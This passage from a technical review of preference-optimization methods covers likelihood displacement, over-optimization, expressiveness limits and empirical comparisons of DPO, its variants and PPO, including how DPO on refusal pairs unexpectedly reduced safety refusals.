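| Rejected | −38 | −58 | −20 | −2.0 |

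The margin is now 1.5 and the loss has dropped to 0.201, even though the chosen answer is about 148 times less likely than at the start. The lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair. IPO would not prevent this, because log-probabilities of −45 for the chosen answer and −48 for the rejected one give exactly its target gap of 5, measured relative to the reference model.

Several groups saw this happen in real training runs in 2024, and Zephyr's log shows it as well. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, suspected pairs in which the two answers differ by only a few tokens. Their repair, DPO-Positive (DPOP), subtracts a penalty whenever the chosen answer is less likely than it was under the reference model. If $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the two differences in the table, the margin becomes

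$$\beta\big(\Delta_w-\Delta_l-\lambda\max(0,-\Delta_w)\big).$$

With $\lambda=5$, the pair in the table would have a margin of −1.0 and a loss of 1.313, above the starting value of 0.693. The easiest way to lower the loss is then to make the chosen answer likely again.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the effect likelihood displacement and found it in a much simpler setting. They trained a model with DPO on a single prompt, a statement to agree or disagree with in one token. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" reduced the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, while the probabilities of "Maybe", "No" and "Never" rose. The problem can therefore occur without long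 answers or large datasets.

The cause is how a language model scores tokens. Each token has its own vector, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the model's internal state. A DPO step moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, one for agreement and one for emphasis. If the chosen token "No" is $(-1,0)$ and the rejected token "Never" is $(-2,1)$, the state moves in the direction $(1,-1)$.

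| Token | Vector | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| Never (rejected) | (−2, 1) | −3 |
| Yes | (1, 0) | +1 |

Training has raised the probability of "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but it has raised the probability of "Yes" relative to both. If "Yes" was more likely than "Never" before training, "No" becomes less likely. "Yes" gains because the vectors for "No" and "Never" have so much in common that subtracting one from the other leaves a direction that points toward agreement.

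For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal states. Let $H_w$ be the sum of these states over the tokens of the chosen answer and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is $\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$. The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that the internal states are freely adjustable, but experiments supported its prediction. When the researchers trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores, the chosen answers lost more probability the higher the score was, and gained probability in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which Pal and colleagues had suspected, did not predict the effect.

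### How DPO removed refusals

Displacement did the most damage in an experiment on safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most harmful requests and had each write two answers to every prompt in the SORRY-Bench test set. They marked refusals as better, then trained the models with DPO on these pairs to make them refuse more often. Instead, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama 3 8B Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

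For more than 70% of the prompts, both the preferred and the rejected answer were refusals. Training the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like training it to prefer "No" to "Never", shifted some probability from refusal to compliance.

The drop did not occur when the loss included an SFT term, which directly rewards the chosen answer's likelihood. Filtering the data to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates further. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals declined again when more pairs were kept. A developer who has paid for the labels may not want to throw away 85% of them. It would be less wasteful to collect pairs whose answers differ more clearly. When Razin and colleagues used SORRY-Bench's own human-labeled answers, which came from many different models, the chosen answers became more likely and refusals did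 not decline.

These results are a serious warning for anyone who trains an already cautious model on its own answers. They are less relevant to general chat training, where Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless, since models like Zephyr improved despite it. Lambert writes that the practical effect of displacement is not well known, and lists two further repairs: Cal-DPO, which adjusts the optimization, and AlphaPO, which changes the shape of the reward.

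### Over-optimization without a separate reward model

The original DPO paper left open whether DPO suffers from over-optimization, as RLHF does. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the DPO paper, returned to the question a year later. The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$ each. They had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

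All three methods over-optimized. As the policy moved away from the reference model, its win rate rose and then fell. With a weak KL constraint, most runs peaked within the first quarter of an epoch. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost at once. IPO drifted less than the other two at the same setting, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no over-optimization. This evidence from real language models supported Azar and colleagues' argument.

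The curves fit a formula that earlier work had found for RLHF. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, performance follows

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the set-up. The peak is at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. This formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the data do not single out one formula. The similarity to RLHF is more important than the exact shape.

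The peak is hard to find because, among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs ranked correctly showed any clear relation to the win rate. The only reliable check is to generate answers and have someone judge them. The peak can also come much later with a different model, dataset and learning rate, as it did for Zephyr, which scored best after three full epochs. The length penalty described earlier changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

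Since DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, Rafailov and colleagues looked for another explanation and found one in how little the data constrain the policy. A dataset covers a tiny fraction of the possible answers, and the loss compares only those. Many policies can therefore reach the same loss, including some that put much of their probability on answers nobody has compared. In a toy experiment with one preference between two short sequences, all three losses made both sequences less likely and moved substantial probability to unseen ones.

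The same study gives a reason to treat some fall in likelihood as an ordinary part of learning rather than a fault. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers before DPO, so the average log-ratio of those answers is approximately $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta]$, which starts at zero and can only fall below that as the policy changes. In the Reddit experiments, win rates rose as this average fell, and dropped only after it had fallen a long way.

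### If the policy cannot represent the reward

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can represent every distribution over answers, which a real network cannot do. Gopalan and colleagues asked what DPO does when no setting of the network's parameters matches the true reward. They assumed otherwise ideal conditions, with preferences that follow Bradley–Terry exactly, unlimited labels and perfect minimization of the loss. Their general results also assume a large $\beta$, which keeps the policy close enough to the reference model for a linear approximation to hold.

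Under these conditions, DPO picks the implicit reward whose predicted preferences come closest to the true ones, weighting each pair of answers by how often it appears in the data. If no available implicit reward matches the true reward, the outcome depends on which comparisons are in the dataset.

Their example has three answers with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the best, middle and worst answers probabilities proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta=0$, where all three are equally likely. The table shows the result for $\beta=1$ when nearly all comparisons are of one kind.

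| Comparisons in the data | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| Middle against worst | 9% | 67% | 24% | 1.85 |
| Middle against best | 51% | 19% | 31% | 2.20 |

In the second row, DPO correctly learns that the middle answer beats the worst, but this policy can reflect that only by raising $\theta$, which also makes the best answer less likely. The average reward falls below its level before training, even though every label followed the true reward. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have lowered $\theta$, because it accounts for the rewards of all three answers.

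The algebra is right, but a policy with one parameter is an extreme case. Zephyr's near-zero training loss shows that a network with 7 billion parameters can fit nearly every preference in its dataset. For such models, limits on what the network can express probably matter more for answers outside the dataset than for those in it.

Gopalan and colleagues proposed a repair, AuxDPO, which adds a trainable offset to the implicit reward of each answer in the data. The offsets absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent, and a penalty keeps them from changing the solution RLHF would reach. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question. The original model answered 25.4% correctly. DPO raised this to 27.1%, IPO to 31.7%, DPOP to 32.6% and AuxDPO to 39.3%. A model learns few new facts from preference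 data, so much of the gain may come from better handling of the question format. The tests had no RLHF baseline and no ratings of chat answers, so the results do not show that AuxDPO closes the gap the theory describes.

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) compared DPO and RLHF with unlimited data and found that which method does better depends on which model is too limited. If both the policy and the reward model are expressive enough, the two methods reach the same optimum. If only the policy is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and if only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. If both are too limited, either method can do better.

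Shi and colleagues found a case where limited data favors RLHF over DPO, even when both models are expressive enough. If the reward depends on only $k$ out of $d$ features, DPO's error with $n$ samples is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model designed to use few features can achieve an error of about $(k\log d)/n$. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, that is roughly a 14-fold difference, ignoring constants. Whether human preferences are this sparse is an open question.

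### Is DPO equivalent to RLHF only under a condition?

A more sweeping claim followed in 2026. Yang and colleagues state that DPO and RLHF optimize the same objective if and only if every pair in the data satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}>-\frac{r^*(x,y_w)-r^*(x,y_l)}{\beta},$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward. They assume Bradley–Terry preferences and take the chosen answer to be the one with the higher true reward. The condition means that RLHF's best policy gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

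The worked pair can violate this condition. The left side is −2. If the true reward gap is 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the right side is −1, and the condition fails. RLHF's best policy then has a log-ratio of $-2+1=-1$ between the chosen and rejected answers, so it is still 2.7 times as likely to write the rejected one. Yang and colleagues are right that this can happen and that it is a legitimate compromise between reward and the KL penalty.

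This does not show that DPO has a different goal. With a reward gap of 0.1, labelers choose the better answer only 52.5% of the time. Over many labels, including the 47.5% that favor the other answer, the DPO loss is lowest when the margin is exactly 0.1. That again puts the log-ratio at −1, so the two methods agree even on a pair that violates the condition.

The mistake is in the "only if" half of the proof. Yang and colleagues take RLHF's optimal policy, make the chosen answer slightly more likely, and observe that $-\log\sigma(u)$ falls. This step counts only the labels that favor the chosen answer, and it never uses the assumption that the condition fails. If it were valid, it would show that DPO and RLHF disagree on every pair, which contradicts the other half of the theorem. Yang and colleagues in effect rediscovered the problem of one-sided labels described in 2023 by Azar and colleagues,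 who also proved that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy whenever the Bradley–Terry loss has a finite minimum. That proof does not require the reference model to favor the better answer.

Yang and colleagues found that the condition failed for 45.5% of pairs with Llama 3 8B Instruct at $\beta=0.1$. This rate is less alarming than it sounds, because the sign of the log-ratio probably depends more on which answer is shorter than on which is better. An answer's log-probability falls with every additional token, and the reference model's log-ratios had a standard deviation of 46.7, while the reward term averaged only 0.2.

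Their experiments do show that a bad reference model hurts DPO. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on rejected answers from 20% to 40% of the dataset, then ran DPO on the rest. The resulting models had length-controlled win rates of 15% to 17% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Their own method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), reached 24% to 28% from the same starting points. They did not run RLHF for comparison, and RLHF would have used the same bad reference model in its KL penalty.

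CPO subtracts $\gamma\,(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x))$ from DPO's margin, so the policy has to reach a larger margin before the loss becomes small. With whole-answer probabilities, the subtracted term is absurdly large (about $7\times10^{16}$ for the worked pair and the recommended $\gamma$ of 0.25), so a working implementation has to rescale the probabilities somehow.

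### SimPO, KTO and ORPO

Three other variants became well known in 2024, mainly because they need less memory or different data.

SimPO, by Meng, Xia and Chen, drops the reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big)\Big].$$

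The constant $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected answer's. Averaging the log-probability over tokens keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. A 50-token answer with a log-probability of −40 scores −0.80 per token, which is higher than the −0.95 of a 40-token answer at −38. Because the loss does not refer to a starting model, it is no longer linked to the RLHF objective. It still depends only on the difference between two scores, so it does not rule out likelihood displacement.

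KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), by Ethayarajh and colleagues, does without pairs. Each answer needs only a label of good or bad, such as a user's thumbs up or down. In the notation of *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024), its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[w(y)\,(1-h(x,y;\beta))\big],$$

where $w(y)$ sets the relative weight of good and bad answers. For a good answer, $h$ is $\sigma(\hat r_\theta-z)$, where $\hat r_\theta$ is DPO's implicit reward and $z$ is a baseline that estimates how far the policy has drifted overall. For a bad answer the sign inside $\sigma$ flips. Because $\sigma$ flattens out at both ends, answers that the policy already scores very high or very low hardly affect training. The shape comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses.

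ORPO, by Hong, Lee and Thorne, merges SFT and preference training into one stage without a reference model. It adds a preference term to the SFT loss on the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\Big)\Big],\qquad \text{odds}(y)=\frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)},$$

where $p(y)$ is the answer's average probability per token (a geometric mean). The SFT term works against likelihood displacement, much like the one that Razin and colleagues tested.

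Yang and colleagues compared most of these losses on the same model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, with the same preference data. R-DPO is the length-penalized version of DPO.

| Training | Reference model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.5 | 19.2 |
| DPO | yes | 25.1 | 28.9 |
| R-DPO | yes | 25.0 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | no | 25.9 | 30.0 |
| IPO | yes | 20.4 | 26.9 |
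| KTO | yes | 17.4 | 23.1 |
| ORPO | no | 17.3 | 21.7 |
| CPO | yes | 26.6 | 32.6 |

SimPO's lead over DPO is within the margin of error on Arena-Hard. CPO's lead there is larger, but CPO's inventors ran the comparison. KTO and ORPO did much worse than DPO, though the test suited neither. The data came in pairs, which KTO does not need, and the model had already gone through SFT, which ORPO is meant to replace.

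The ranking also changes with the test. IPO did much worse than DPO here but better on MMLU-Pro in Gopalan and colleagues' experiments, so neither result shows that one loss is better in general. Lambert considers the choice among these algorithms far less important than the starting model and the data. The studies he cites for this include a 2025 comparison whose title describes the differences between the algorithms as "a blur".

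## 2024: DPO and PPO compared on the same data

By early 2024, DPO led many academic benchmarks, while OpenAI and Anthropic had built ChatGPT and Claude with PPO. It was unclear whether DPO was the better algorithm or only the one that small teams could get to work. The 2023 DPO paper had reported a lead over PPO, but only for small models and without a usable PPO baseline for dialogue. Two studies in 2024 tested PPO more carefully. In April, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that DPO is flawed in principle, and reported that well-tuned PPO beat it in every test. In June, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) also found PPO ahead in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, but by less than a point on average. They found that the choice of preference data made a much larger difference.

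### A counterexample with three answers

Xu and colleagues prove that every policy RLHF could end with also minimizes the DPO loss on the same preference pairs, but that some policies that minimize the DPO loss could not come from RLHF. The theorem assumes that RLHF developers fit a reward model to the pairs as well as possible and then find the best policy for it under the KL penalty.

The first half follows from the derivation of DPO. The best policy for a reward has an implicit reward that predicts the same preferences. So if the reward fits the preferences as well as any reward can, its best policy minimizes the DPO loss. DPO can therefore also produce a policy that exploits an error in the reward model.

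For the second half, they give an example with three answers and a single preference pair, in which A beats B.

| Policy | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimizes the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| RLHF's best policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Write $a$ and $b$ for the policy's probabilities of A and B. The reference model gives both answers the same probability, so its terms cancel and the DPO loss is

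$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{a}{b}\Big)=\log\Big(1+\Big(\frac{b}{a}\Big)^{\beta}\Big).$$

The DPO loss is zero whenever $b=0$ and $a>0$, regardless of where the remaining probability goes. A policy that outputs C nine times out of ten can therefore minimize the loss, even though the preference data contains no comparison involving C. RLHF cannot produce that policy, because its optimum gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, and C's reference probability is zero.

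The example depends on that zero reference probability, which DPO's derivation rules out and a language model never assigns. If the reference probabilities are instead 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the policy in the middle row still minimizes the DPO loss, but RLHF can also reach it, because the single preference pair does not constrain the reward for C. At $\beta=0.1$, a reward for C that is 0.61 higher than A's would make C nine times as likely as A. Whenever the reference model gives every answer some probability, each policy that minimizes the DPO loss is also RLHF's best policy for its own implicit reward. The two sets of policies are then the same, so the claim that one is smaller does not hold for real language models.

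The example also shows only which policies minimize the loss, and training may not reach all of them. If a model stored a separate score for each answer, a DPO step would raise A's score, lower B's and leave C's unchanged. Training from the reference model would then move toward the same policy as RLHF. C's score can rise only if the answers share parameters, as they do in a neural network. This is how "Yes" gained probability in the experiments on likelihood displacement.

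The two methods still differ in practice, because PPO applies the KL penalty to whatever the policy writes. Moving C from 0.01 to 0.9 would lower the reward by $0.1\times\log 90\approx 0.45$ each time the policy writes C. DPO's loss does not directly penalize this increase. Xu and colleagues saw this difference in a toy problem with eight prompts, eight answers and small neural networks. The reward model overrated some answers that were missing from the data, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favoring them. DPO raised the probability of one such answer from 0.11 to 0.23.

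The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the DPO paper, repeats the counterexample for any split of probability between A and C. It concludes that DPO is unsuitable when the preference data cover the possible answers poorly. That advice is sound even when no probability is exactly zero, because poor coverage leaves much of the policy to chance.

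### Safety and dialogue

The first large test used SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues marked the more helpful answer as chosen if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Their starting model, Llama 2 7B after SFT on the Alpaca data, gave safe answers 41.6% of the time, according to the dataset's own evaluation model. DPO raised this to 55.4% and PPO to 99.5%.

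The researchers suspected that DPO did badly because Alpaca's answers differ so much from those in SafeRLHF. Further SFT on SafeRLHF's safe answers before DPO raised the safety rate to 71.8%. Removing pairs whose two answers had the same safety label raised it further. The appendix reports how the same filters affected PPO. Helpfulness in the table is relative to Beaver, the model released with the dataset.

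| Pairs used for training | DPO, safe (%) | DPO, helpfulness | PPO, safe (%) | PPO, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71.8 | −1.62 | 99.5 | 1.69 |
| All except those with two unsafe answers | 80.8 | 2.46 | 92.6 | 5.88 |
| Only those with one safe and one unsafe answer | 95.8 | −2.86 | 94.9 | −8.04 |

PPO is clearly better in the first two rows, but DPO is better in the third. There, the reward model had only safety left to learn from, so it scored refusals higher, and the PPO model often declined to answer. The main results compare PPO from the first row with DPO from the third. These are each algorithm's safest runs, but they used different data. So the claim that PPO won in all cases is too strong, though PPO needed much less help from filtering and extra SFT. Repeated rounds of DPO on new samples matched PPO's safety rate, but the answers were still less helpful.

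The second test used Anthropic's dialogues, again with Llama 2 7B. A reward model from OpenAssistant, which was not used in training, gave average scores of 0.532 to the SFT model, 0.611 to DPO and 0.718 to PPO. GPT-4 then compared the DPO and PPO models' answers to 100 prompts. PPO won 42, DPO won 30, and the other 28 were ties, which included every case where the verdict changed with the order of the answers. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. Human raters also favored PPO, by 45 to 29 with 26 ties, so the lead is probably real, but it is not large. Against the dataset's chosen replies, PPO won 57 and lost 22, while DPO won 55 and lost 24.

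DPO was more sensitive than PPO to gaps in the data. When Xu and colleagues trained on only one part of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, DPO's OpenAssistant score was 0.544, barely above SFT, and PPO's was 0.602.

The training was not evenly matched. PPO ran for five epochs, and the team kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data, while DPO ran for two epochs. DPO's learning rate was $10^{-6}$, twice Zephyr's. The team tried several batch sizes and values of $\beta$ for DPO but listed no other learning rate. A lower one might have helped DPO, given how much the learning rate had mattered in 2023.

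### Programming contests

PPO's largest advantage was in code. APPS is a collection of programming problems at three levels of difficulty, and CodeContests contains harder problems from competitions. Both include test cases that allow automatic checking. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by CodeLlama 34B, Meta's programming model, after different kinds of training. On APPS the model had five attempts at each problem. On CodeContests it wrote 1,000 programs per problem, ran them on the public tests and submitted ten.

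| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 15.2 |
| DPO on programs from the dataset | – | – | – | 0.0 |
| DPO on the model's own programs | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 22.4 |

PPO scored 22.4% on CodeContests, compared with 16.4% for AlphaCode, an earlier 41-billion-parameter system from DeepMind. DPO made the model worse in every case. After one epoch of training on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, the model wrote a lot of meaningless code and solved no problems. Likelihood displacement is a plausible cause, since correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem can have much in common, but Xu and colleagues did not measure it.

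These results provide little evidence about learning from human preferences, because PPO had no reward model. It received 10 points for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise, a setup now called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). DPO used only pairs built from the same tests. When the model failed to write any correct program for a problem, the team used a solution from the dataset as the chosen answer, which made the data partly off-policy. PPO also trained for 16 epochs, while the team stopped DPO after one because the model was getting worse.

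PPO did not always help either. The 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama solved 29.4% of introductory APPS problems after PPO, compared with 30.0% after SFT alone. But PPO depended far less than DPO on prior SFT. Without SFT, the 13-billion-parameter model solved 13.8% of APPS problems on average after PPO and 0.24% after DPO. With SFT first, it solved 15.1% after PPO and 12.8% after DPO.

### The settings PPO needed

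Xu and colleagues also wanted to know why PPO had done poorly in other academic work. They started with a plain version of PPO and added three changes, one after another:

- **Advantage normalization** rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard range, so that unusually large rewards do not dominate an update.
- **A larger batch** of 512 answers instead of 64 makes each update less noisy.
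- **A moving-average reference** lets the reference model slowly follow the policy, so the KL penalty no longer ties the policy to the original SFT model.

| Version of PPO | Dialogue, reward score | APPS, introductory (%) | APPS, competition (%) | CodeContests, any of 1,000 programs correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No PPO (SFT) | 0.532 | 38.6 | 3.9 | 12.0 |
| Plain PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
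| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| + moving-average reference | 0.718 | 44.4 | 9.1 | 21.4 |

Plain PPO cut the model's success rate on introductory problems by more than half, so a team that stopped there would reasonably have concluded that PPO did not work. The researchers say the larger batch helped most, but on introductory problems and CodeContests the biggest gain in the table came from advantage normalization. On dialogue, none of the three changes made much difference, and even plain PPO scored well above DPO.

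The moving average also changes the objective. The equivalence between DPO and RLHF assumes a fixed reference model, so the best version of PPO was solving a slightly different problem, in which the policy could move further from the SFT model.

### Fourteen preference datasets

Ivison and colleagues, several of whom had built Tülu 2, tested a wider range of abilities. They first used DPO alone to train the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 SFT model on 14 datasets, counting two versions of UltraFeedback separately. Their 11 benchmarks cover factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following, and the last column of the table averages these six categories.

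| Preference data | Source | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| SHP-2 | web | 500,000 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| StackExchange | web | 500,000 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| PRM800k (math) | people | 6,949 | 54.7 | 91.9 | 43.4 | 56.9 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | people | 20,465 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
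| Chatbot Arena 2024 | people | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | people | 9,686 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| Anthropic's dialogues | people | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | people | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | models | 19,465 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| Capybara | models | 7,563 | 57.5 | 91.5 | 46.1 | 57.2 |
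| Orca pairs | models | 12,859 | 57.9 | 90.5 | 46.2 | 57.2 |
| Nectar | models | 180,099 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | models | 60,908 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, mean of four ratings | models | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

Training on the best dataset raised the SFT model's average score by 4.2 points, while training on the worst lowered it by 5.3. Dataset size was a poor predictor of the result. HelpSteer, whose annotators rated several qualities of each answer separately, did as well as Anthropic's dialogues despite having about a seventeenth as many pairs. Training on Chatbot Arena votes improved instruction following but sharply lowered the safety score, which suggests that the site's users often voted for the less cautious answer.

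Preference training mostly changed how the model answered. Factuality stayed between 54.7 and 55.7 for every dataset, compared with 55.4 before DPO. The gain in truthfulness from UltraFeedback is more convincing than Zephyr's, because this version of the dataset excludes TruthfulQA's questions.

UltraFeedback was the best dataset, and Ivison and colleagues tried to find out why. They made three subsets of 10,000 prompts with answers from strong, middling or weak models. The average scores after DPO were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, so pairs written by GPT-4 and its closest rivals worked no better than pairs from models such as Alpaca 7B. They concluded that GPT-4's choice between the answers matters more than the quality of the answers.

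A later study, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), concluded instead that DPO's performance depends mainly on the quality of the chosen answers and less on the rejected ones. The two findings may be compatible. In the UltraFeedback subsets, a stronger group of models improved both the chosen and the rejected answers, so the contrast between them may have shrunk. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) also supports the importance of data. It kept the DPO procedure fixed, scored the pairs in several open datasets with a reward model, and combined the better ones into a mixture called UltraMix, which outperformed larger individual datasets.

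### Five datasets, two algorithms

For the main comparison, Ivison and colleagues trained the same SFT model with both DPO and PPO on five of these datasets. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs each to save computing time. PPO's reward model was trained on the same pairs that DPO used, and PPO's prompts came from the same dataset. The last four columns show PPO's score minus DPO's.

| Preference data | DPO average | PPO average | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
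|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| Anthropic's dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 |
| Mean | 57.7 | 58.4 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 |

PPO had the higher average on all five datasets, by 0.7 points overall. The lead is statistically significant (p < 0.05), but single datasets heavily influence some of the category means. PPO's 2.3-point lead in safety comes from Chatbot Arena, and on the other four datasets it was slightly less safe than DPO on average. Much of its lead in reasoning comes from Nectar, which also accounts for most of its deficit in truthfulness.

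PPO's lead was most consistent in coding, where it beat DPO on every dataset. On average, DPO lowered the SFT model's coding score from 45.1 to 43.5, while PPO raised it to 46.4, so about half of PPO's lead comes from DPO's drop below the SFT model. The two methods scored nearly the same on factuality and instruction following, though PPO did 3.4 points better on AlpacaEval 2. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models were much more likely to work through a math problem step by step without an example to copy, which may explain some of the gains in reasoning.

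The choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Average scores for DPO models ranged from 54.7 when trained on Chatbot Arena data to 61.0 when trained on UltraFeedback, a spread nine times PPO's mean lead over DPO. On UltraFeedback, DPO raised the model's average from 56.8 to 61.0, and using PPO instead added another 1.2 points. A team with mediocre preference pairs and a working DPO setup would gain more from better pairs than from switching to PPO.

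*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, summarizes the study as an 8% improvement from better data against 2.5% from PPO. The 8% is a gain over the SFT model in truthfulness and instruction following, while the 2.5% is PPO's largest lead over DPO in math. The ranking is right, but the ratio between the figures means little because they measure different things.

The same pattern appeared with Llama 3 8B, a newer base model, which averaged 61.3 after SFT on the Tülu 2 data. DPO raised this to 64.1, and PPO to 64.9 with a reward model of the same size. (One sentence in the paper says that DPO did better here, but PPO's average is higher.) These tests cover only two families of base model, and none of them is multilingual, although Tülu 2's largest drop after DPO was in languages other than English.

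### Larger reward models and chosen prompts

Unlike DPO, PPO can be improved through its reward model and through the prompts for which the policy writes answers. Ivison and colleagues compared reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, trained either on UltraFeedback or on a mixture of six datasets with about 260,000 pairs. They tested each reward model directly by having it pick the best of 16 answers from the SFT model, and then used it in PPO training.

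| Reward model | Gain from picking the best of 16 | GSM8K after PPO (math) | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | +5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | +7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | +10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | +9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The 70B UltraFeedback reward model was much better at picking answers than the small one, but it raised the PPO average by only 0.6 points, mainly through a five-point gain on GSM8K. The reward models trained on the mixture also picked answers better than the small UltraFeedback model, yet PPO did slightly worse with them. Evidently, a reward model that picks answers better does not necessarily produce a better policy. The 70B model also tolerated a weaker KL penalty. With Llama 3 8B, it raised the average from 64.9 to 65.8.

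PPO benefited from prompts that closely matched the test. Training with a 70B reward model on questions from GSM8K's training set, without their answers, raised the GSM8K score from 46% to 62%. Adding general math and coding prompts to UltraFeedback did not improve the overall average, and with Llama 3 8B it cut the average to 58.9, below the SFT model's. The 13B UltraFeedback reward model did worse on any prompts that differed from its training data. The ability to use unlabeled prompts is an advantage of PPO only if the reward model can score the answers.

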